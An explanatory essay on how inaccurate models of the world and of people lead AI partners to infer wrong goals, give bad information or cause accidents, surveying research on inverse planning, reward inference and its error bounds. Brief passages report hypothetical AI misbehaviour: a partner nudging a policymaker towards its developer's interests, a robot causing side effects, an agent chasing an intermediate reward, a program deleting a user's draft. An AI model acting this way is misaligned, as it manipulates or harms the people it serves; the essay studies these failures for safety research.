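# How flawed models of the world and of people make AI partners fail

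## What does an AI partner's model of the world and of people consist of?

An AI partner is an artificial intelligence system that works with a person on a shared task by advising, planning or acting. Examples include programming assistants, medical chatbots and household robots. An AI partner relies on assumptions about how the task works and about the person it is helping, even if nobody wrote those assumptions down. If they are wrong, an otherwise capable partner can give bad help.

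A cook asks a kitchen assistant, "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?" She has not named the dish, so the assistant has to guess it, because pizza calls for thin slices and a soup to go with bread calls for chunks. The assistant also has to guess what she knows, since an experienced cook does not want a lesson on peppers and a beginner may not realise that raw mushrooms will make the base soggy. Finally, it has to know what people take for granted and don't mention, such as not cutting salad with a knife that has just been used on raw chicken, and asking about allergies before adding nuts.

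The assistant's world model is what it assumes about vegetables, knives and ovens, and about what its own actions will do. Its human model covers the cook's goals, beliefs, knowledge and limits, and what she is likely to do next.

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building machines that learn and think with people*, use the cook's request to describe CLIPS, a program that infers goals from words and actions. They set three requirements, phrased from the user's side, for "thought partners", meaning AI partners that share in the thinking as well as the work. "You understand me" means the partner grasps a person's goals, plans, limits and possibly false beliefs, and adapts its approach to an expert, a layperson or a child. "I understand you" means people can readily follow what the partner does and says. "We understand the world" means both work from a shared and accurate picture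 of the task. These requirements call for a human model and a world model. Being understandable also takes a human model, because the partner has to predict how the cook will interpret its actions.

### Goals, beliefs and choices in numbers

Collins and colleagues want designers to build these models deliberately, starting from the idea that people choose roughly the best actions given their goals and constraints. Researchers in this tradition rely heavily on three mathematical tools.

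A reward function represents a goal by assigning numbers to outcomes. For the kitchen, it might give +10 for a pizza on the table by seven, −1 for every dirty pan and −1,000 for serving nuts to a guest with an allergy. A designer can write the partner's reward function by hand, or the partner can try to work out the cook's reward function from what she does and says.

Bayes' rule governs the working out. It tells a reasoner how to revise the probability of a hypothesis when evidence comes in:

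P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a cook with dough on the counter is 60 per cent likely to be making bread and 40 per cent likely to be making pizza. Suppose also that a pizza-maker would ask for vegetables 60 per cent of the time and a bread-maker 10 per cent. If the cook asks for vegetables, pizza has a weight of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and bread 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the probability of pizza rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06) = 80 per cent.

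The "six times in ten" had to come from somewhere. The designer needs a rule that links goals to behaviour, and a rule under which people always pick the best action is too brittle: one odd move by the cook would rule out her real goal for good. The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions more often:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Here Q(a) measures how well action a serves the goal, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose that for a pizza-maker, Q is 2 for slicing mozzarella and 1 for grating cheddar. She slices mozzarella 50 per cent of the time at β = 0, 73 per cent at β = 1, and more than 99 per cent at β = 5.

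This treats human error as noise scattered around the best choice, but much human error is systematic. A cook who wrongly believes that the oven heats quickly will put the pizza in too early every time. Collins and colleagues therefore add resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, and so go wrong in systematic ways. This makes the human model more realistic, but it also adds more parts that can be wrong.

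### Explicit and implicit models

The reward function and the probabilities above make up an explicit model. An engineer can open it, find 0.8 beside "pizza" and change the number. Collins and colleagues favour structured models like this partly because people can inspect and edit their parts.

A language model, a system trained to predict text, has no such table. Researchers who say one has a world model infer this from its outputs or from activity inside the network. The term "world model" is also used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it covers video generators, learned simulators and more, and that even a policy, a rule that only specifies what to do in each situation, can be viewed as containing an implicit model.

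*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An observer can extract this model from the agent's choices, and it gets more accurate as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random, although the reconstruction is poorer for the random ones. The theorem does not guarantee such a model in a partner that does well only on a narrow range of tasks, and many tests measure this narrow competence.

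Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that such tests can mislead. They trained the kind of network behind language models on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, without a map. Almost every next turn the networks proposed was legal. The researchers then applied a stricter check, called compression, which tests whether two different routes to the same corner, with the same destination, leave the same onward routes open. A true map scores 1. A network trained on shortest paths scored 0.10, and one trained on random wanderings scored 0.50.

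Vafa and colleagues explain the gap with a thought experiment about a Connect-4 board a thousand rows high, on which the players keep dropping discs until it is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without keeping any record of the board. Commercial language models showed a similar gap on logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle it was given but scored 0.21 on compression.

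### Three deficits and three harms

Collins and colleagues warn that models that are not accurate, robust or cognitively grounded enough can lead a would-be thought partner to pursue the wrong goals, give wrong or misleading information, or violate safety constraints. A model can have one of these qualities without another.

Accuracy is how well a model matches the facts in the conditions it was built for, and robustness is how well it still matches them when people, wording or conditions change. The Manhattan network trained on shortest paths was accurate but not robust. On ordinary trips, 99 per cent of its routes were valid. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of its turns with random legal detours, the figure fell to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, fewer than one route in ten was valid.

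A partner can also make the opposite mistake and treat every cook as the average cook. Its performance then drops little when it works with a stranger, but it suits few cooks well. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention a weather forecaster with a related fault, who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Those forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often it rains, but they can't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

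Cognitive grounding is how far a human model reflects the way people actually perceive, remember, reason and choose. Suppose a cook keeps salt in the left cupboard, but yesterday someone moved it without her knowing and put flour there. A partner that has learned her habits will correctly predict that she will reach for the left cupboard. If its human model has no place for false beliefs, it will conclude that she wants flour and hand it to her. A partner with a grounded model would predict the same reach, but tell her where the salt is. Predicting behaviour accurately therefore does not show that a model represents the reasons for it correctly, and help usually depends on those reasons. WatChat, another program that Collins and colleagues describe, helps programmers by looking for the mistaken belief behind their surprise.

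The warning cites one work for each harm. For wrong goals it cites *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which begins with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, made no exception for food, and starved. They study what happens when a reward function includes only some of the things a person cares about. In their example, the designer of a content recommender values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, which all compete for users' limited attention. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement scores highest with about 7 of each, and if the other two drop to zero, the total is about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, if the trade-offs between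 the goods meet certain conditions and a neglected good can fall far enough, pursuing any fixed incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level.

The warning cites Kalai and Vempala on false information. They show that a calibrated language model must make up some facts even when its training text contains no errors. These are arbitrary facts, such as who had what for lunch last Tuesday, that no one could work out from a general rule.

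On safety constraints, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates accidents with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot knocks over a vase because its objective covers only cleaning, and it pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine an incomplete objective, Kalai and Vempala examine the statistics of rare facts, and Amodei and colleagues examine a mixture of causes. None of these works studies a partner that has misread a person. They give good reason to think that the three harms can occur, but showing that a poor model of people produces them requires separate evidence.

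### A wrong model, a wrong objective or a slip

Suppose a guest with a nut allergy falls ill after eating the assistant's pesto. The assistant may have believed the jar was nut-free, or assumed that the cook had already checked, in which case its model was wrong. It may have known what was in the jar but had a reward function that counted only how fast dinner arrived, in which case the objective was at fault. Or the model and the objective may both have been sound and the assistant picked up the wrong jar, which is an error in execution. The three failures look the same to the guests but need different repairs. For example, better information about nuts would not help an assistant whose objective ignores them.

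Amodei and colleagues draw much the same distinction between model and objective. They separate cases where the designer wrote down the wrong objective from cases where the objective was right but the system's beliefs were not good enough to produce good behaviour. The system may have learned from too little data or poor data, or been unable to represent enough. They add a further case, in which the right objective exists but is impractical to consult often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask about every object.

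A flawed objective can do damage even when an agent predicts everything correctly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a small example in which the designer gives an agent a large reward for reaching its final goal and a slight reward for a step that is useful only for getting there. The agent that earns the most reward on average stays at the step and never reaches the goal. Similarly, a kitchen assistant with a small bonus for sharp knives might keep sharpening knives instead of cooking.

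Slips are harder to recognise, and the Manhattan networks have become a test case. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes produced by the network trained on random wanderings, found streets running in impossible directions, and concluded that the network's map was incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal activity and disagreed. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually produced the right turn for the new location.

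Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network's map is accurate but that the network loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes. Late in a long trip, with the destination still far off, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the code for another takes over. The network then proposes a turn that would be legal at the other intersection but is illegal at the current one. When the researchers artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The repair was imperfect, but even partial success would be hard to explain if the network had no map.

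However, they could read only 12.7 per cent of intersections to the same standard in the network trained on shortest paths, which detours had defeated so easily. Its world model itself looks poor. The two networks have similar designs and both produce illegal turns, but they seem to fail for different reasons, which their routes alone would not have revealed.

The boundaries are even less clear when people are involved. A partner that infers its goal from the cook relies on its model of her, so if it misreads her, it also learns the wrong reward function. Determining which fault came first in a deployed system requires experiments designed for that purpose.

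### Risks beyond a single task

All of these failures occur within one task. Oktar, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships*, add risks that arise when one person uses a thought partner for a long time and when a whole society uses them. At each level they separate risks of performance (whether the partner works as it should) from risks of utilization (whether people use it as they should).

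| Level | Performance | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A medical partner steers a doctor towards diseases that are common worldwide but rare locally | Doctor and partner reach a misdiagnosis together, and it is unclear who is liable |
| Individual | A partner nudges a policymaker towards policies that benefit its developer | A doctor who always relies on a partner gets worse at forming diagnoses |
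| Societal | Central banks lean on one system, and an outage disrupts monetary policy | Officials who all use the same partner come to think alike and miss local needs |

The commentary proposes these categories but does not measure how often each problem occurs. Only some of the problems involve a flawed model. The partner that leads a doctor to look for locally rare diseases has a world model that ignores where the patient lives. Manipulation is nearly the opposite case, since a partner that models the policymaker accurately can steer him better. Collins and colleagues likewise warn that models of people can be used to mislead and surveil them as well as to help them. Diagnostic skill could decline even if the partner had no faults. To detect this decline, Oktar and colleagues suggest regularly assessing professionals with and without the partner.

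## How does a wrong model of a person lead to the wrong goal?

Goal inference means using what a person does and says to work out what they want. It includes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function behind a person's behaviour, and inverse planning, which infers the goal and plan that would have produced that behaviour.

The partner first lists the goals the person might have and gives each a starting probability. For each goal, it then estimates how likely someone with that goal would be to behave as this person did. It combines the two probabilities for each goal using Bayes' rule, as in the pizza example. Finally, it acts on the result, for instance by fetching whatever the person most probably wants.

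*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses this procedure to model how an observer interprets someone else's actions. The program treats every combination of goal and starting situation as a candidate explanation. The general formula also includes the person's beliefs, which may differ from the facts. The version the program runs assumes that the person knows the true situation, so it needs no separate term for beliefs.

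The human model supplies the probabilities in the second step. If that model is wrong, the partner can do the remaining arithmetic correctly and still infer the wrong goal.

### The hidden butter

A cook takes margarine from the fridge. Her partner knows the fridge also holds butter, and it initially considers her equally likely to prefer either one. Suppose her favourite is worth 1 more to her than the alternative, and β, the reliability of her choices, is 2. Under Boltzmann rationality, a cook who prefers margarine takes it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and a cook who prefers butter takes margarine with probability 0.12. After one choice, the partner therefore assigns a probability of 0.88 to her preferring margarine. Each further choice of margarine multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, so after three choices the probability is 0.9975.

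In fact, the butter was behind the milk and she never saw it. Either kind of cook would have taken margarine every time, so her choices are not evidence about her taste, and the probability should still be 0.5.

A more cautious partner would allow a 50% chance that the butter had been out of her sight the whole time. It would then have to track two unknowns, her taste and what she could see.

| Margarine choices in a row | Trusting partner: she prefers margarine | Cautious partner: she prefers margarine | Cautious partner: butter out of sight |
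|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The cautious partner becomes less sure of her taste as she keeps taking margarine, because an unbroken run suggests that margarine was the only option she could see. Even a margarine lover who could see both would take butter about one time in eight, so she would have only a 28 per cent chance of choosing margarine ten times running.

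The difference affects whether the partner asks or guesses. Suppose that buying the wrong spread causes the cook a loss of 1 and that answering a question causes her a loss of 0.1 in annoyance. After one choice, the trusting partner expects a loss of 0.12 from guessing, so it should ask. After three choices, it expects a loss of only 0.0025, so it stops asking. The cautious partner still has good reason to ask after ten choices.

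The trusting partner also corrects its mistake more slowly. If someone moves the butter to the front after three rounds and the cook takes it, the cautious partner's belief that she prefers margarine drops from 0.63 to 0.19. The trusting partner's belief drops only from 0.9975 to 0.98, because it treats all three earlier choices as real evidence that she prefers margarine. More choices like those would make it even more confident in its mistake.

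### Options that the person did not have

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of error in general. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

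The error enters the Boltzmann formula through the choice set C, the options the robot assumes she was choosing from:

P(c | goal, C) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′))

Here r(c) is how well option c serves the goal, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C, including those the robot assumes she rejected. A choice is evidence about her goal only in comparison with the options she rejected, so a robot with the wrong list of those options draws the wrong conclusion about her goal.

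Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid containing lava. The robot had to work out how much they minded lava and long journeys, then plan its own route. The researchers measured regret, meaning how much worse that route was for the person than the one the robot would have planned with the correct choice set. They compared five types of mismatch, with 24 cases of each.

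Median regret was zero for all five types, because the robot's beliefs usually did not shift enough to change its route. Mean regret was far higher for one type than for the others, at 2.06. In that type, the person had some options that the robot had not considered, the robot assumed she had others that she lacked, and the best route was among those she lacked. The worst-case regret was 24.7, compared with 1.2 and 1.6 for the two most similar types.

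In those worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person can choose only between two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. On the robot's list of her options, this route is the longest and crosses the most lava, so the robot concludes that she likes long journeys and lava. The butter example is similar but smaller. If the cook prefers butter, she took the worst item on her partner's list because it was the only item on her own.

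Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer in doubt should give the robot a large choice set. When the robot's list included options the person didn't have, but the best option on the list was available to the person, the mistake helped very slightly on average. That advice would not have helped the trusting partner, whose list was already longer than the cook's. They also describe a more direct safeguard. If a person picks something the robot had treated as impossible, the choice shows that the robot's list is wrong, and the robot can fall back on a safe default.

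The researchers drew most of the choice sets at random, so the experiment does not measure how often real blind spots reverse a preference. They also tested one realistic bias, in which a simulated person took "goal" to mean "finish" and considered only routes that ended at the goal square. She showed the robot a long route through lava, although she would have been better off with a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Regret was 0.67.

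### People who do not look far enough ahead

A person may have every option and still overlook the later consequences of each. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and measured how well an observer could recover their reward functions. In one small grid, a modest reward lies nearby and another lies further away, beyond a hole in the ice. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead never considers the distant reward and walks to the near one. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the near reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

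In the simulations, these mistakes were so damaging that the observer could do better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its starting beliefs. This is a serious problem for the standard assumption, because a partner normally watches people to improve on its first guess.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can help an observer that knows about it. They simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever the reward function, so watching him removed less than 1 per cent of the observer's uncertainty. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swung off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to him, so watching him removed about half of the uncertainty.

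Even an imperfect account of the bias can help the observer. In many of the simulations, modeling the person as short-sighted, but to the wrong degree, still gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because a simulated person's reward function is known. Researchers in this field usually have to infer a real person's reward function from what the person does or says, then check the program's inference against their own. If the researchers and the program share a wrong assumption about people, the check will pass even though both are wrong. Simulations avoid this problem, but they contain only the biases that researchers thought to put in.

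### False beliefs about how things work

A cook carrying a hot tray takes a shortcut across a wet floor. The shortcut saves her effort worth 1, and a fall would do her harm worth 10. She thinks her chance of slipping is 5 per cent, which makes the expected harm 0.5 and the shortcut worthwhile. The real chance is 20 per cent, so the expected harm is 2 and she ought to walk round. An AI partner that assumes she knows the real chance can explain her choice only by concluding that she rates the harm of a fall at less than 5. It therefore underestimates by more than half how much she minds being hurt, and it may plan riskier routes for her.

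In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) respond by also inferring from the person's behaviour what she believes her actions will do. A partner using this approach could conclude that the cook fears falling and misjudges the floor, and could warn her.

### Limited attention

The cook might also know that wet floors are slippery but not have noticed the puddle. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model this kind of lapse. Building on resource rationality, they assume that a person plans with a simplified mental picture of the situation, which includes only what seems useful. Habit also affects what the picture includes, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay less attention to ice than someone from North Dakota.

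The researchers simulated drivers on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. The ice itself carried no penalty, but a car that drove onto it had a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways, possibly into something that did. They recorded 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice and gave them to an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program.

The program assumed that the driver had noticed everything. It could add a reward for driving on ice and adjust how noisy and impatient it assumed the driver to be, but it still could not reproduce the behaviour. The real driver used the two icy gaps between the cones about equally often. The program's version mostly used one of them, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach its destination. In this case, the driver's behaviour came from an oversight, and no preference that the program could represent would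 account for it.

A program that accounted for limited attention could estimate how strongly a simulated driver tended to ignore ice or cones. It had more difficulty with parked cars, because hitting one is so serious that even a driver inclined to ignore them usually attends to them, and the inclination barely affects the driving. Banerjee and colleagues also tested the method in traffic scenes recorded on real roads, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving from each simulated driver.

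However, the program was given the drivers' real goals and had to estimate only their attention. An AI partner usually has to estimate both, and the two can be hard to separate.

### Information missing from the record

Sometimes the person has seen something that the partner has not. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the hospital's data set leaves out blood pressure, a program that studies the data may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time, even though every decision was right.

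Economists have long interpreted apparent inconsistency this way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey covering economics and machine learning, explains that economists usually assume people choose the best action given information that the researcher cannot see. This assumption leads to the same softmax formula as Boltzmann rationality, but the noise represents what the researcher cannot see rather than the person's mistakes. An assistant that treated the doctor's unexpected choices as mistakes might "correct" her just when she was acting on information missing from the chart.

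Benac and colleagues assume that the experts are right and calculate, for each patient, the smallest adjustment to the reward function that would make every decision look nearly optimal. They applied this to real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. The adjusted version matched 89 per cent of the clinicians' actions, compared with 63 per cent for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

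Those two figures do not show that the records were incomplete, because the method has up to 120 adjustable numbers for each patient's stay and would also fit decisions that were plain mistakes. When the researchers hid everything except the time, the adjusted version still matched 90 per cent. The size of the adjustments is more informative. It was 13.7 with only the time and 5.6 with the full record, and in simulations it also grew with the amount of information hidden. The method assumes that the clinicians can be trusted, but the less one trusts them, the more the remaining 5.6 may reflect medical error rather than missing information.

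### People who are still learning what they like

All of these cases assume that the person has settled preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers someone who is still learning what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries every genre before finding that she likes thrillers best. A recommender that treats her early choices as settled taste will infer that she likes variety and keep offering it.

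The proofs cover two kinds of learner. The first learns well enough that the average shortfall from her poor choices shrinks to zero over time. An observer that copies her latest choice will soon do nearly as well as she does, but in the worst case it can learn nothing else about her preferences, however long it watches. If someone picks thrillers every night, for example, a recommender may be unable to tell whether she hates every other genre or enjoys them all equally until it runs out of thrillers and has to offer something else.

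The other learner keeps making Boltzmann choices as her estimates improve, so she sometimes picks her second or third favourite. An observer can work out how much she likes each genre from how often she picks it. If she watches twice as many thrillers as comedies and β is 2, the gap in how much she likes them is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer that counts her choices will get steadily closer to her real preferences, provided she keeps choosing every genre reasonably often. But the observer has to know β, because if β were really 1, the same counts would imply a gap twice as large.

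### Can behaviour alone reveal what someone wants?

Adding the missing feature of human behaviour to the model, and inferring it along with the goal, seems to remedy each of these problems. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a partner cannot learn all of a person's biases and preferences together, however much data it has.

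They describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her skill, biases and blind spots. The partner sees only the actions, and many combinations produce exactly the same actions, as with the cook and her margarine.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Margarine | Takes what she likes most | Buy margarine |
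| Butter | Reliably takes what she likes least | Buy butter |
| Nothing in particular | Takes margarine out of habit | Buy either |
| To do whatever she is already doing | Takes what she likes most | Leave her alone |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward. They assume that the partner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help. Whatever the partner decides to do, some reward function that fits all the evidence gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

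Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many fit the same data, does not rule out the silly rows of the table. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The program for a cook who wants butter and always picks what she likes least is hardly longer than the program for a cook who wants margarine and picks what she likes most, because they differ by only two minus signs. The program for a cook with no wants and fixed habits is shorter still, because it only has to describe what she does. A realistic program must also record which of her actions reflect wants and which are mistakes.

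This part of the argument is less certain than the proof. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore make their claim only for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely.

The same problem arises in physics, where someone could split the history of the universe into physical laws and starting conditions in equally silly ways. It doesn't matter for prediction, because an engineer can use any split that gives the right results. But a partner that is meant to help has to act on the reward function alone, and the rows of the table would lead it to buy different things.

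Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI partner needs assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these from behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. People evidently have them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

### How far modest assumptions go

The necessary assumptions may be quite weak. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They first assume that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This rules out planners that change arbitrarily from one task to the next, but it doesn't rule out the cook who consistently picks what she likes least.

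To exclude her, Shah and colleagues try two further assumptions separately. One is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The other is that the partner already knows what the person wanted in some tasks, so it can learn the person's biases from those tasks and allow for them in others. Neither assumption comes from behaviour alone, so both are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Both are also much weaker than assuming that every error is random noise.

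Shah and colleagues use the example of a graduate student to show the appeal of learning a person's biases instead of assuming them. The student starts a paper a month before the deadline and expects it to take two weeks, but she underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. A program that assumes the wrong bias, such as an excessive liking for immediate rewards, might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. It could then delete her draft so that she can write it again. A program that had learned from her other projects that she always underestimates the work might avoid this mistake.

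The researchers tested the idea on simulated people with several biases, who moved around small grids. A neural network learned to imitate the person's planning, and the researchers then worked backwards through the network to find the reward function. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned inaccurately, which harmed the results far more than learning the biases improved them. An exact planner with a slightly wrong theory of human rationality did better overall, even when the network could learn from tasks with known rewards.

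This supports only half of the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. Modest assumptions can remove the ambiguity in principle, but in 2019 Shah and colleagues could not turn them into a method that beat a conventional one. The poor results came from the network rather than from any flaw in the assumptions, so a better network might do better. Shah and colleagues recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about bias. The simulations by Chan and colleagues support that recommendation, since a roughly correct theory of a person's bias was often enough.

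Inferring preferences from ordinary behaviour can be useful even without a full theory of human error. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers make such trips often and mostly know what they want from them, so it is fairly safe to assume that they choose well. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, that assumption is weakest for tasks that people find difficult, which are often the tasks they want a partner for.

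## How much error in a model is too much?

No model of people or of the world is perfect, so a designer has to decide how much error is acceptable. Researchers have worked out mathematical limits for errors in the model of people, the model of the world and the objective.

### When a nearly correct human model is good enough

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees a nearly correct inference about what that person wants. If it does, each improvement in the model should make AI partners more reliable; otherwise, inferring goals from behaviour will stay risky however much psychologists learn.

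To measure the error in a human model they use KL divergence, which compares the true probability of each action, P(a), with the probability that the human model predicts, P̂(a):

D = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / P̂(a))

D measures how far the human model's predictions are from the person's actual choices, and it is zero when the two match. If a cook takes margarine 80 per cent of the time and her partner's human model predicts 73 per cent, D is about 0.013. One or more numbers, θ, describe what the person wants, such as how much more she likes margarine than butter. The error in the inference is the squared distance between the true value θ* and the partner's estimate θ̂.

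Their first result is discouraging. It concerns choices along a continuous scale, such as how far to turn the dial on a hob. For any human model, any set of observations and any ε above zero, however small, there could be a person for whom

D < ε, but (θ̂ − θ*)² > ½ × the largest possible squared error

Suppose a cook likes low heat and behaves almost exactly as the human model predicts, except that she picks one setting near the top of the dial a thousand times as often. The setting covers only a millionth of the dial, and she still picks it less than once in a thousand turns, so D is below 0.01. But if her partner sees only one turn, and it is one of these, it will conclude that she likes high heat.

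This cook is contrived. Her quirk appears at exactly the setting the partner happened to observe and not at the settings on either side. Only people with her taste have it, so a cook who liked the heat a little higher would not. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

### A limit on the error, and its condition

The second result rules out such people by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave. In an example from Hong and colleagues, if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make her prefer vanilla. More generally, if an action becomes less likely as a person cares more about something, it does not become more likely again when she cares even more. On a graph of the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, so it has at most one peak.

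If this holds for both the person's real behaviour and the human model, then

E[(θ̂ − θ*)²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D]

The expected squared error is at most 2/c times the divergence averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. Because the limit applies to the squared error, halving the largest possible error requires a human model with a quarter of the divergence.

The error that the formula allows depends heavily on c. Suppose the cook likes margarine 0.5 more than butter and β is 2. A partner that assumes Boltzmann rationality expects her to take margarine 73 per cent of the time, but habit raises the true figure to 80 per cent. After many observations, the partner will estimate the gap in her liking at 0.69, an error of 0.19. If nobody's gap can exceed 1 in either direction, c is about 0.31 and the formula allows an error of up to 0.29, which is reasonably close to the real one. If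 gaps of up to 3 are possible, c falls below 0.01 and the formula allows an error of nearly 2, although the real error is still 0.19. The value of c falls because people with strong preferences take their favourite almost every time, so their behaviour reveals little about how strong the preference is.

Ordinary behaviour can also break the condition. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid on which moving up is the best choice if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Similarly, a cook who cares little about bread might go to the shop for a ready-made loaf, a keener one might stay at home to bake, and the keenest might go to the shop for better flour. A partner that sees a cook leave for the shop could infer that she cares very little or very much about bread, and a small error in its model of human behaviour could switch its estimate from one to the other.

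When the limit's condition fails, the designer can still put a value for c into the formula and get a reassuring answer, with no sign of the failure. Hong and colleagues say that relying on the limit in this case could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

### What the experiments add

Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to a person's false beliefs about what her actions do, or to an error in the partner's assumption about how much she discounts the future. But the multipliers can be huge. The multiplier for false beliefs is 75,000 in their own grid experiments, which have five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor γ of 0.98, meaning that each step of delay takes 2 per cent off a reward's value. A bound that loose rules out almost nothing, so the experiments are more informative.

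In those experiments, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal or settle for a smaller reward nearby. Three times in ten, she moved in a direction she had not intended. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. The partner had to infer how much the goal was worth to them, and it assumed they had neither fault. On all three maps, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward. The size of the false belief predicted this error less well, because the same false belief changed behaviour much more on one map than on the others.

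The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The partner had to infer the pad's position from the player's steering. Simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning produced the same pattern as before.

Finally, the researchers collected flights from ten colleagues at Berkeley and trained a network to imitate the pooled flights. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers mixed the imitation with a near-perfect pilot in various proportions and used each mixture as the partner's human model. The partner located the pad more accurately when its human model contained more of the imitation.

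This is encouraging but narrow evidence. The partner had only one number to infer, and pooling the flights removed the differences between players. The mixtures also moved steadily towards the right answer. Real improvements to a human model may be less smooth, since correcting one bias can expose another that the first had been cancelling out.

### Which errors a partner can tolerate

The kind of error can matter more than its size. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors would not change an AI partner's conclusions if the AI partner had unlimited data.

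| The partner's assumption | How the person really behaves | What the partner is sure to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The same, but with a different β | Its ranking of all possible plans |
| Boltzmann rationality | Errs in some other way, but takes the best action most often in every situation | Which plans are best |
| Perfect choices | Makes mistakes | Nothing |
| Any of the standard human models | Has a different discount factor, or different beliefs about what her actions do | Nothing |

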